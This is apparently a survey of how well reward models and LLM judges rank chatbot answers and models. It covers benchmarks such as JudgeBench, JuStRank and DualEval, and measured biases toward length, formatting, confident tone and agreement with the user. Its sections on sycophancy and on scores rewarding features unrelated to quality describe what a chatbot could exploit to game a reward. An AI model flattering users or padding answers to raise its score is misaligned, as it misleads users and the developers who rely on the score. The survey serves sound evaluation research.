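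The most relevant row for comparing chatbots is Skywork Gemma 27B, which had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on single pairs but ranked the 20 chatbots best. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) suggests using accuracy to choose a discriminator for ranking answers and Spearman's ρ to choose one for ranking models. A rule that always picks the longer answer reached 59.8% accuracy, higher than three of the nine reward models, but its ρ was only 0.34.

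Results from public reward models may also understate how well reward models can do with private data. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model picked the answer that people preferred in 72% to 88% of pairs, depending on the domain, while a public one did so in 57% to 71%.

### Harder tests

When two answers come from different chatbots, a discriminator can sometimes pick the right one by recognizing the stronger chatbot's style. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues took both answers from the same chatbot. They had GPT-4o attempt hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times, and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. JudgeBench contains 350 such pairs.

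*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) also takes all the answers to each prompt from one model, but compares them on how well they follow instructions. The benchmark has 842 prompts with about five requirements each, some carried over from earlier turns of a conversation or set by the chatbot's operator. People, or in some cases a program, checked each answer against each requirement. One answer ranks above another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. Annotators also removed pairs in which the lower-ranking answer was better in some other way, such as writing quality, so that a reward model doesn't lose points for scoring the better-written answer higher.

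*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then a request to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, casual one with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. The best answer depends on the request, so a reward model that ranks the four answers the same way every time fails. However, the requests and answers are synthetic, and real users may say what they want less clearly.

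| Test | Best trained reward model | Best single LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 66.6% (Athene 70B) | 67.7% (GPT-4o) |
| Checkable answers in Preference Proxy Evaluations | 69% (Athene 70B) | 68% (Claude 3.5) |
| JudgeBench | 64.3% (Skywork Gemma 27B) | 80.9% (o3-mini) |
| IF-RewardBench, Kendall's τ | 0.13 (Skywork V2 Llama 8B) | 0.51 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| RMGAP, pairs | 70.0% (Skywork V2 Qwen 8B) | 69.8% (Qwen3 235B) |

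Reward models did about as well as LLM judges on votes and styles but far worse on JudgeBench and IF-RewardBench, where the judge often has to work something out. JudgeBench understates the difference because its LLM judges had to be right with the answers shown in both orders. The same rule exaggerates some results that favour reward models. Tan and colleagues point out that an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 62.3%, while the Llama model it was built on scored only 40.9% as a prompted judge, but some of that gap must come from the stricter rule for judges.

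More reasoning helped a lot on JudgeBench, where OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its low reasoning setting and 80.9% at its high one. Tan and colleagues also found that models judged answers about as accurately as they solved the same problems themselves. A standard reward model returns a score without working through the problem first, which may explain why four of the five reward models were right on exactly half of the 42 coding pairs. The o3-mini result dates from early 2025, and general models have become much stronger since.

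A judge may also have particular trouble recognizing its own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's answers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Developers often build a reward model from their own chatbot, as Meta did for Llama 2, so the reward model could have similar trouble recognizing the chatbot's mistakes, although Tan and colleagues didn't test that.

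On IF-RewardBench, the dedicated reward models had average rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.13. If there are no ties, the highest of these means ordering only about 57% of pairs correctly, compared with about 76% for Gemini 3 Flash. The best of these reward models was the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2, where it found the answer that obeyed a precise instruction 66% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. Each of those prompts had one added rule that a program could check. The model evidently did not do as well with several requirements at once, or with ones that need interpretation. Not every general language model did better, since Llama 3.3 70B reached only 0.05 as a judge.

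Wen and colleagues also had judge models check each requirement on a list separately. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 0.51 to 0.57, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.61, while people doing the same task reached 0.76. The models did worse when the answers came from stronger chatbots, probably because these made fewer and subtler mistakes. A developer comparing two good trial versions would have answers like these to judge.

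RMGAP found that LLM judges can also be inconsistent when a request is reworded. Zhou and Li reworded each request twice without changing its meaning and checked whether all three versions gave the same ranking of four answers. The rankings stayed identical in 58% of cases for the best Skywork reward model but in only 16% for Qwen3 235B, which ranked all four answers in one step. Asking Qwen3 to score each answer separately raised its consistency to 40% but lowered its accuracy on pairs of answers to 58%. When Qwen3 ranked all four answers together, it and the Skywork model each picked the best one about 49% of the time.

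Zhou and Li also compared a reward model with a DPO-trained chatbot built on the same Llama model. The reward model was right on 62.7% of pairs, while the chatbot's implied scores were right on 55.4%. Together with Tülu 2's near-chance result on older human preferences, this suggests that a reward model is a better choice than DPO-implied scores for developers who can train or download one.

### Unfamiliar prompts and answers

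A reward model learns from the answers of chatbots that existed when people labelled the data, but developers use it to score answers from newer chatbots. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of unfamiliar text on a small reward model trained on English texts and summaries by translating the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

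| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts (the texts to summarize) | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Answers (the summaries) | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers did more damage than unfamiliar prompts. They also made the predicted probabilities, and therefore any soft win rate, less reliable.

LeVine and colleagues then changed random words to vary how unfamiliar the text was. With a moderate number of changes to the answers, the reward model became overconfident because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With very many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original text. Slightly unfamiliar answers may therefore be riskier than bizarre ones, because the model's confidence is a worse guide to its errors. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers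 expected. The reward model seems to have judged many summaries largely without using the texts they summarized, which would make it a poor check on whether a summary is faithful.

One method tries to detect unfamiliar text from the scores themselves, using the formula −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. By this measure, a randomly chosen pair with translated answers looked less familiar than an ordinary pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For translated prompts, the figure was 63%. The formula depends on the raw level of the scores, which preference training does not determine.

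These results all come from one small, old reward model, and translation is an unusual kind of change, so they don't show how much accuracy a current reward model would lose on next year's chatbots. A developer can measure that by collecting labels for some of the new chatbots' answers and comparing the reward model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on older chatbots' answers.

### Testing where reward models disagree

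If two reward models prefer the same answer, a label for that pair cannot show which of them is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, save labelling effort by looking for the pairs on which two reward models differ most. They first rescale each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the whole collection of answers. For reward models A and B, they then select the prompt and pair of answers with the largest value of

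| [s_A(a₁) − s_A(a₂)] − [s_B(a₁) − s_B(a₂)] |,

where s_A and s_B are the rescaled scores, and a₁ and a₂ the two answers. If A puts a₁ ahead by 0.6 and B puts a₂ ahead by 0.3, the value is 0.9. A referee chooses the better answer, and the reward model that agrees gets a win.

Luo and colleagues compared ten reward models on answers from 20 chatbots to 1,000 prompts. They selected ten cases for each of the 45 pairs of reward models, which made 450 cases to judge, and turned the wins into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model. The number of cases doesn't grow with the number of prompts or answers, so a developer can search a much larger collection for disagreements between reward models without paying for more labels.

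The ranking differed greatly from RewardBench 2's. Skywork Gemma 27B came first, agreeing with the referee in 91.6% of its cases. The eight-billion-parameter Skywork V2 Llama, the leader on RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9%. When two reward models choose opposite answers, the referee can agree with only one of them, so the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%, and would do so even if all ten models were excellent. Skywork V2 Llama's low rate therefore doesn't mean that it is wrong three times out of four on ordinary pairs.

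The rescaling may also have affected the result. If a reward model gives one extremely low score, rescaling squeezes its other scores together, leaving only small gaps between them. The selection then depends mostly on the other model's gaps and picks cases in which that model is very confident, and perhaps more likely to be right.

Claude Sonnet 4, rather than a person, judged every case, so the ranking shows which reward models agree with Claude on disputed answers. Skywork Gemma 27B, which ranked first here, had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models Frick and colleagues tested on both human votes and checkable answers, yet it was the best of the five reward models on JudgeBench. A developer choosing between two reward models could use the same selection method on answers from their own chatbots and have people judge the disputed pairs.

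## Does the discriminator rank whole models as people do?

A discriminator that often picks the wrong answer can still rank models well, as Skywork Gemma 27B did in Frick and colleagues' test. Whether it does depends on which models benefit from its errors.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

Suppose people prefer model X's answer to the baseline's on a share w of prompts, with no ties. A discriminator agrees with them on a share a of prompts, and is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer they preferred. X's win rate according to the discriminator is then

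aw + (1 − a)(1 − w) = ½ + (2a − 1)(w − ½).

If a is 0.7, a human win rate of 60% becomes 54%, and one of 45% becomes 48%. Every win rate moves towards 50% by the same proportion, so the models stay in the same order as long as a is above 0.5. But the gap between these two models shrinks from 15 points to 6, so the developer needs about six times as many prompts to detect it.

Uneven errors can reverse the order of two models, as they did for the invented discriminator P, which was right on 90% of prompts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) give the general rule in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If a discriminator agrees with people on a fraction *a* of prompts for each model, either score can be wrong by up to 1 − *a* in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the order of two models only if they differ by more than 2(1 − *a*). To guarantee the order of models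 two percentage points apart, the discriminator would have to agree with people more than 99% of the time.

That is the worst case, and real errors usually fall somewhere in between. *Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) measures where by taking model A's lead over model B according to the discriminator, subtracting A's lead according to people, and dividing by the number of errors. Suppose people judge 300 pairs and give each model 100 wins, with 100 ties. A discriminator that turns ten of B's wins into wins for A gives A a lead of 20, so its score is 20/10 = 2, the maximum. If a discriminator instead makes 20 errors of this kind, ten in favour of each model, its score is 0 and its results correctly show the models as level.

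Von Däniken and colleagues applied this score to automatic metrics for translation, summarization and dialogue. The size of the score had almost no correlation with answer-level accuracy (−0.01), so a test on labelled pairs would not have revealed which metrics favoured particular systems. COMET-22, a trained translation metric, ranked one set of human translations far lower than human raters did. Conversely, in *Judging the Judges* (2024), a simple text-matching rule ranked models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, although it agreed with people much less often on single answers.

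### JuStRank: 63 models and 48 judges

Gera and colleagues tested reward models on this task at a larger scale. They took answers from 63 models to 500 difficult prompts and had 48 judges score every answer, which produced about 1.5 million scores. Eight of the judges were reward models. The other 40 were made by giving each of ten general language models four kinds of instruction: give a mark from 0 to 100, choose one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", say whether the answer is good, or compare it with an answer from an early GPT-4. The reference ranking covered 59 of the models and was based on about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes on difficult English prompts.

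The table gives each reward model's best result, with the best LLM judge for comparison. The last two columns show decisiveness and bias towards particular models.

| Judge | Kendall's τ with Arena | Decisiveness (α) | Bias (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B (LLM judge, five labels) | 0.827 | 4.76 | 0.079 |
| URM 8B | 0.823 | 1.84 | 0.085 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.800 | 1.84 | 0.092 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.786 | 2.46 | 0.100 |
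| OffsetBias 8B | 0.765 | 1.39 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.731 | 2.35 | 0.113 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.728 | 1.90 | 0.098 |
| GRM 3B | 0.716 | 2.30 | 0.114 |
| Eurus 7B | 0.643 | 2.49 | 0.138 |

A τ of 0.823 means that URM ordered 91% of model pairs as Arena's voters did. The 59 models form 1,711 pairs, so the best LLM judge ordered only about three more pairs correctly than URM. Even that lead is slightly inflated, because the table shows each judge's best result, which was chosen from up to sixteen results for a language model (four instructions and four ways of combining scores) but only four for a reward model. The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice between reward models and LLM judges, since the reward model Eurus ordered only 82% of pairs correctly.

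The method of combining scores made little difference for most judges. But for seven of the eight reward models, ranking by average score matched Arena slightly better than ranking by win rate. The difference was largest for ArmoRM, with 0.800 for averages and 0.762 for win rates. The size of the gaps between scores apparently contained some useful information that win rates leave out.

Gera and colleagues also compared these results with RewardBench, the older test on single pairs, and found that the judges with higher accuracy there were not always better at ranking models. Some newer reward models may fit RewardBench's pairs too closely, because their developers try to do well on it, and the LLM judges had slightly different instructions in the two tests. Both could explain part of the mismatch.

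#### Exaggerated leads

Gera and colleagues compared the judges' win rates with people's for 968 pairs of models, each with at least ten Arena votes that picked a winner. Many judges got the order right but exaggerated the lead. Where people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. The researchers call such judges decisive.

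Decisiveness is measured by fitting a curve that converts human win rates into the judge's. The curve is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution whose two parameters both equal α. At α = 1, it leaves win rates unchanged. At α = 2, it converts a win rate w into 3w² − 2w³, so 60% becomes about 65% and 80% becomes about 90%. The eight reward models had α values between 1.4 and 2.5, while some LLM judges exceeded 5.

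Differences in taste among voters could produce this pattern. If 80% of people prefer X's answer on every prompt, a judge that always sides with the majority gives X a win rate of 100%. The judge disagrees only with people who chose the weaker model, so its errors all favor X but don't change the ranking. Alternatively, the judges may reward the style of strong models. Gera and colleagues could not tell how much each cause contributed.

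A decisive judge is useful to a developer who only wants to know which model is better. Distinguishing a 65% win rate from an even result takes fewer than half as many prompts as distinguishing a 60% win rate from one. The more decisive judges also tended to rank the models better, with a correlation of 0.55 between α and τ. But a developer shouldn't report a 90% win rate from a decisive judge as an estimate of how often people would prefer the model. Meta's reward models may have overstated Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT partly because of their decisiveness.

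#### Bias towards particular models

Errors that favour one model regardless of its strength are more harmful. Gera and colleagues used the fitted curve to remove the general exaggeration, then averaged the remaining difference between the judge's and the human win rates over each model's opponents. Most judges strongly overrated the chatbot Athene-70B (not the reward model with a similar name) and often put it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which came 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Because so many judges made the same errors, averaging their scores would not have removed them.

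A judge's overall bias, δ, is the standard deviation of these differences across all the models. For URM it was 0.085, so its win rate for a typical model was off by about 8.5 percentage points. If its errors for two models are independent, the gap between their win rates is typically off by about 12 points (8.5 × √2). URM still ordered 91% of pairs correctly because the models ranged from very weak to very strong, so many gaps were much wider than 12 points. Judges with a larger δ tended to rank the models worse (δ and τ had a correlation of −0.56).

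Two trial versions of one chatbot may well be less than 12 points apart. But they are also likely to have similar styles, and a bias that raises both scores equally doesn't change their order. The δ values can't show how much of the bias two related models would share, so JuStRank gives a developer comparing them only limited guidance.

### DualEval: a private and a public reward model

*DualEval*, from June 2026, reports much less encouraging results for public reward models. Researchers from Arena and two universities had 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer each of 1,300 Arena prompts once. Two reward models scored the answers. One is Arena's own unreleased model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than five million human preference pairs. The other is a public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

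The researchers ranked the 18 models by average score and compared this ranking with Arena's leaderboard for the same kind of prompt. In each domain, they also tested both reward models on 120 to 376 pairs of answers for which a human voter had picked a winner. The last three rows of the table are for benchmarks with known answers.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Other expert questions | Everyday prompts |
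|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on human-labelled pairs** | | | | |
| Private reward model | 73.9% | 87.5% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| Public reward model | 57.3% | 70.8% | 65.5% | 59.6% |
| **Spearman's ρ with Arena's leaderboard** | | | | |
| Private reward model | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | – |
| Public reward model | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.22 | – |
| Benchmarks alone | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.70 | – |
| Private reward model and benchmarks | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.83 | – |
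| Public reward model and benchmarks | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 | – |

With only 18 models, these correlations are imprecise. The lowest, 0.22, has a rough 95% interval of −0.27 to 0.62, and the highest, 0.87, has one of 0.69 to 0.95. The private reward model's advantage on other expert questions is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but in mathematics the corresponding intervals overlap.

Accuracy on single pairs doesn't explain the difference in ranking. On other expert questions, the public reward model ranked the models far worse than the private one did, though it was only six points less accurate, a gap that could be due to chance with 200 pairs. If its errors had been equally likely whichever model gave the better answer, a human win rate of 70% would have become 56% by the formula above. The 300 prompts in this domain are enough to put nearly every pair of models with that win rate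 in the right order. So the public reward model either was biased towards some of the 18 models or was much less accurate on their answers than on the labelled pairs.

On the 500 everyday prompts, the correlation between the two reward models' rankings was only 0.25. The paper gives no leaderboard correlation for these prompts, so the only reason to trust the private reward model's ranking more is its higher accuracy on labelled pairs. The ranking looked very precise by the usual standard, since the 95% interval for a typical model's rank was one place wide when the researchers resampled the prompts. But replacing the reward model changed the order far more than replacing the prompts did.

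#### What the benchmarks add

The method that gives the paper its name combines reward scores with results from tests such as programming problems and competition mathematics. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each question q has a difficulty b_q and a sharpness a_q. The chance that the model succeeds is

p = σ(a_q(θᵢ − b_q)).

For a benchmark question, the researchers fit p to the record of right and wrong answers. For an open-ended prompt, they convert the difference between two models' reward scores into a probability of preference, then fit that probability to the difference between the models' values of p. Each model has the same ability in both parts, so a model that solves many benchmark problems tends to get a higher ability even if its answers get low reward scores.

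Adding the benchmarks made the final ranking depend much less on the choice of reward model. With them included, the rankings from the private and public reward models correlated at 0.96 in coding, 0.99 in mathematics and 0.84 on other expert questions. The benchmarks also considerably raised the public reward model's correlation with Arena's leaderboard, but the public reward scores contributed little, because the benchmarks alone matched the leaderboard about as well, and slightly better on other expert questions. For the private reward model, adding benchmarks lowered the correlation with the leaderboard in mathematics from 0.86 to 0.70. Solving competition problems and giving answers people like are related abilities, but a ranking that combines them does not estimate either one separately.

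### Why are the two studies so different?

The difference is larger than it looks, because JuStRank reports Kendall's τ and *DualEval* reports Spearman's ρ. A τ of 0.82 usually corresponds to a ρ of about 0.95. An older Skywork reward model of the same size reached a τ of 0.79 in JuStRank, and the nine reward models in Frick and colleagues' 2024 test had ρ values from 0.69 to 0.95.

The studies differed in several ways, including their models, prompts and reward models. *DualEval*, however, used its private and public reward models to score the same answers to the same prompts, and compared both with the same leaderboards. The models and prompts therefore can't on their own explain why one reward model did well and the other badly, though they may have made the task harder in ways that only the better reward model could handle.

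**Closer competitors.** The 18 "frontier" models ranged from 3rd to 197th place on Arena's overall text leaderboard, so they were not all close competitors. Close competition does make a ranking less certain. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) compared ten models with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and found that four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs were statistically indistinguishable, mostly because the number of prompts was limited. But if 18 models were split into nine neighbouring pairs and every pair swapped places, ρ would still be 0.98. To reach 0.22, a reward model has to move models a long way up or down the list.

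**Stronger answers than in training.** The public reward model's series dates from July 2025, and most of the 18 models came out later. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a gap by training judges on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and testing them on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. Accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer answers for all nine combinations of judge and training method. Training on newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the judges did worse partly because the answers were unfamiliar, not only because they were harder to judge.

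These were language models that could write an explanation before their verdict, not reward models that give a single score. A loss of a few points wouldn't ruin a ranking if the errors were spread evenly across models, but they may not be. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can completely reverse the order of models that are better than it is. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and ten more, and model B gets the same 80 right and five more. The judge marks their extra right answers as wrong and the mistakes it shares with them as right, so A scores 90 and B scores 95. A reward model doesn't mark answers this way, but it could make a similar error if it gives low scores to correct reasoning that it can't follow.

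The private reward model avoided this problem, perhaps because it was larger or was trained on newer answers. The paper doesn't give the dates of the model's training data, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

JuStRank used one mixed set of difficult prompts, while *DualEval* used a language model to help divide its prompts by subject. The public reward model's correlation with the leaderboard ranged from 0.22 to 0.50 across the three subjects, so the prompts probably matter to some extent. But that model did badly on all three subjects, and the private reward model did about equally well on all three.

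The number of training pairs alone can't explain the private reward model's advantage. That model was trained on five million pairs, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 26 million curated pairs for the series that includes the public reward model. An eight-billion-parameter model from that series ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks. The labels may matter too, since language models guided by people supplied many of those in the Skywork collection, while the private reward model was trained on human choices.

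Those choices may have come from Arena's visitors. The paper doesn't name the source of the five million pairs, but Arena built the reward model and has millions of such votes. If they did come from its visitors, the same population supplied the training data, the labelled test pairs and the reference ranking. The researchers kept the test votes out of training, which prevents the reward model from memorizing them but not from learning what Arena's visitors like.

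If the training votes included answers from some of the 18 models, the reward model could also have learned to give high scores to a popular model's style, regardless of the answer's quality. Sun and colleagues' classifier showed that chatbots' styles are distinctive enough for this. A high correlation with the leaderboard would then be weak evidence that the reward model would rank a new chatbot correctly. This could be tested by retraining the reward model without any votes on one of the models and checking whether it still put that model in the right place.

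The public reward model's ranking also correlated weakly with the benchmark results, at 0.20 in coding, 0.45 in mathematics and 0.23 on other expert questions. The private reward model's correlations were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.70. Arena's tastes therefore don't fully explain the public model's poor result, because a reward model that differed from Arena's visitors only in taste could still have ranked the models that solve more problems higher.

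The number of training pairs alone can't explain the results, and close competition is unlikely to explain them. The data can't separate the effects of the private reward model's larger size, its possibly newer training answers, and its human labels from a familiar population. Having URM score the *DualEval* answers and the newer Skywork model score the JuStRank answers would show whether the reward model or the set of answers matters more. Until then, a developer has little reason to assume that a public reward model with good benchmark results will rank current models correctly.

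### A reference that moves

Both studies treat Arena's ranking as the correct one, but it comes from votes on different prompts from the ones they used. The Arena data that Gera and colleagues used didn't include the text of prompts or answers, so they relied on Arena Hard, a set of prompts that its creators designed to resemble those of Arena voters. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted every vote might therefore not reach a τ of 1. The ranking also combines the votes of people with different tastes, so a reward model that matches it well may suit some voters much better than others.

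The voters also change. In a November 2026 study, Chen and colleagues found that the standards of Arena's voters rose over time, and that the later newcomers arrived, the stricter they were from their first vote. The change affected nearly all models alike. Of 18 frequently judged models, 17 would have seemed to be getting worse, although none had changed.

A ranking depends mainly on which answer people prefer, and those preferences looked stable in 2024. From January to August, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner changed by between −1.9 and +1.9 points (95% interval). Rising standards can still affect the size of a lead, because Chen and colleagues, like many who calculate win rates, count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. If the stronger model always wins 66.5% of the votes that pick a winner, and such votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, its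 win rate falls from 61.6% to 59.2%, although people's preferences between the two answers have not changed. A developer who calibrates a reward model on older votes and checks it on newer ones could mistake this drop for a fault in the reward model.

The evidence for stable preferences has gaps. During 2023, when there were few votes, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points from its May level before levelling off in December. The 2024 result averages over many pairs of models, so preferences within some pairs could have shifted in opposite directions. The data also end in August 2024, before any of the 18 *DualEval* models came out.

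Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the comparison. When they estimated each month's shift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average rise in "both are bad" votes on a model's own pairs fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A stricter check would be to have people judge the same few hundred saved pairs of answers every few months, which also keeps the prompts the same. A developer could then find out whether people's judgments have changed before blaming the discriminator.

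## What besides quality raises the score?

Most of JuStRank's judges overrated the same chatbot, Athene-70B. This kind of error can arise when a reward model rewards a feature that has little to do with answer quality. A chatbot whose answers usually have that feature then scores higher on most prompts.

### How a shortcut gets into the score

Preference training gives weight to anything that helps predict the annotators' choices. Suppose annotators chose the longer answer in 60% of training pairs, mostly because the longer answers explained more. A reward model whose only input was length would minimize its loss by scoring the longer answer log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. A real reward model also uses the content, but it misses some of what makes an answer good. Longer answers tend to have more of what it misses, so length itself still raises the score. Length would have no effect if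 the model always identified the better explanation and annotators cared about nothing else.

Suppose someone asks when the library closes. One chatbot answers, "It closes at 8 pm." Another answers, "Thank you for asking! The library closes at 8 pm, so you will need to get there before 8 pm if you would like to go in." The second answer uses 27 words instead of five but adds no information. If the reward model gives it 0.3 more points for its length, the model predicts that 57% of people will prefer it.

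*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in an answer into causal factors, which determine what people prefer, and non-causal factors, such as length or flattery. A robust reward model's score would not change when only the non-causal factors change. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, because the output layer can use whatever the network has extracted from the text.

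### Bias or preference?

People often have good reason to prefer a longer answer, so a correlation between length and score is weak evidence of bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: one from 2023 based on DeBERTa, three from the Skywork V2 series, and one from the Allen Institute for AI. On RewardBench 2, the four newer models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. But padding correct solutions to mathematics problems made the same four models less likely to prefer them to wrong ones.

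Editing an answer is a better way to test whether a feature affects the score than looking for a correlation. The researcher changes one feature, keeps the content the same, and scores both versions, so any difference in score must come from the edit. Whether that difference is a bias still depends on what readers want. Fein and colleagues allow length to affect scores, as long as padding doesn't make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

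*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied such edits to pairs of answers that people had compared. A language model removed a feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. A second language model discarded pairs in which the edit seemed to have changed which answer was better. Two people checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the original order still held in 97. The benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, measures how many of a judge's correct choices become wrong after the edit. The table shows the results for two of the seven reward models and the range over all seven.

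| Feature added to the worse answer | Skywork V2 Llama 8B | Allen Institute Llama 8B | All seven reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 15.5% | 38.2% | 12.5–38.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 20.4% | 35.2% | 20.4–50.2% |
| Assertive tone | 6.3% | 20.7% | 6.3–28.1% |
| Agreement or flattery | 13.7% | 19.8% | 10.5–20.5% |
| Specific details | 7.9% | 18.9% | 7.8–38.2% |
| Emotional tone | 4.7% | 8.6% | 4.7–14.9% |
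| Citations of authorities | 3.6% | 6.3% | 3.5–12.4% |

These figures overstate the bias, because any rewording can reverse a close decision. Across all the edits, including two that mention gender or race, the Skywork model changed 288 choices from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%. The Allen Institute model scored 83.1% before the edits, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost no difference between the two. With the edits, it changed 588 choices from right to wrong and 161 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell to 68.9%.

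The edits for gender and race are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer only, and 15% to 55% of the reward models' correct choices became incorrect. This could reflect prejudice, or a penalty for the oddness of such a statement from a chatbot. Comparing statements of several identities with one another, and with an equally irrelevant opening sentence, would help to separate these explanations.

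### Length

To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues had a small language model solve grade-school mathematics problems many times. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be much wordier, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

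| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model could not tell right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, and it reached 83.7% mostly by favouring the longer text, the length bias that early studies described. The newer models instead penalise longer answers too much. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. The small model that padded the answers may have introduced mistakes, which would justify part of the penalty.

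The direction of the length bias also seems to depend on the prompt. The Allen Institute model penalized padding in mathematics, but in JudgeBiasBench, which uses a wider range of prompts, it often switched to the worse answer when that answer was made longer and the better one shorter. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of length on one kind of prompt and assume it holds for others.

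### Formatting

For six of the seven reward models in JudgeBiasBench, formatting changed more correct choices than any other style edit. Formatting is also the clearest example of how hard it is to change style without changing quality. In one pair, the user had written, "I want to argue with you." Rewriting the worse answer with headings turned it into a useful guide to arguing productively, and the checking model rightly discarded the pair. Two human checkers found that the originally better answer was still better in only 14 of 16 formatting edits, a lower share than for any other feature, so some of the measured bias is probably a sensible response to better organization.

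### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues also compared plain answers with the same answers after a hedge, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They propose that a good reward model should rank the four possibilities in this order:

correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain.

All five models broke the rule. Adding a hedge to the correct answer made them less accurate at choosing it over a plain wrong answer, by an average of 22.6 percentage points over four sets of questions. When both versions were wrong, the hedged one should have scored higher, but on the mathematics questions the four newer models preferred it at most 5.6% of the time. But the Allen Institute model preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

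People may not share this bias against hedging. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study by Lee and others in which LLM judges penalized expressions of uncertainty but human judges did not. If reward models behave like the LLM judges, they will score answers that express justified doubt lower than people would, and answers that state guesses as facts higher.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that reward models often score an answer that agrees with the user above a correct one. Fein and colleagues later made the test stricter by using only questions for which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added the user's suggestion to each question.

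| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A perfect model would score 0% in the left-hand column and 100% in the right-hand one. DeBERTa abandoned about 40% of its correct choices even when the user supported them, so much of its apparent sycophancy is probably instability. The Allen Institute model is a clearer case of sycophancy, because it almost never abandoned a correct choice that the user supported but gave up more than half of its correct choices when the user suggested something else.

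### A familiar style

Reward models tend to score machine text above human text, as *ReMoDetect* showed, and they may also favour particular machines. Fein and colleagues measured how much an answer resembles the writing of a given language model m:

sₘ = log Pₘ(answer | prompt) / (length of the answer in bytes)

Δsₘ = sₘ − (median of s over nine other language models).

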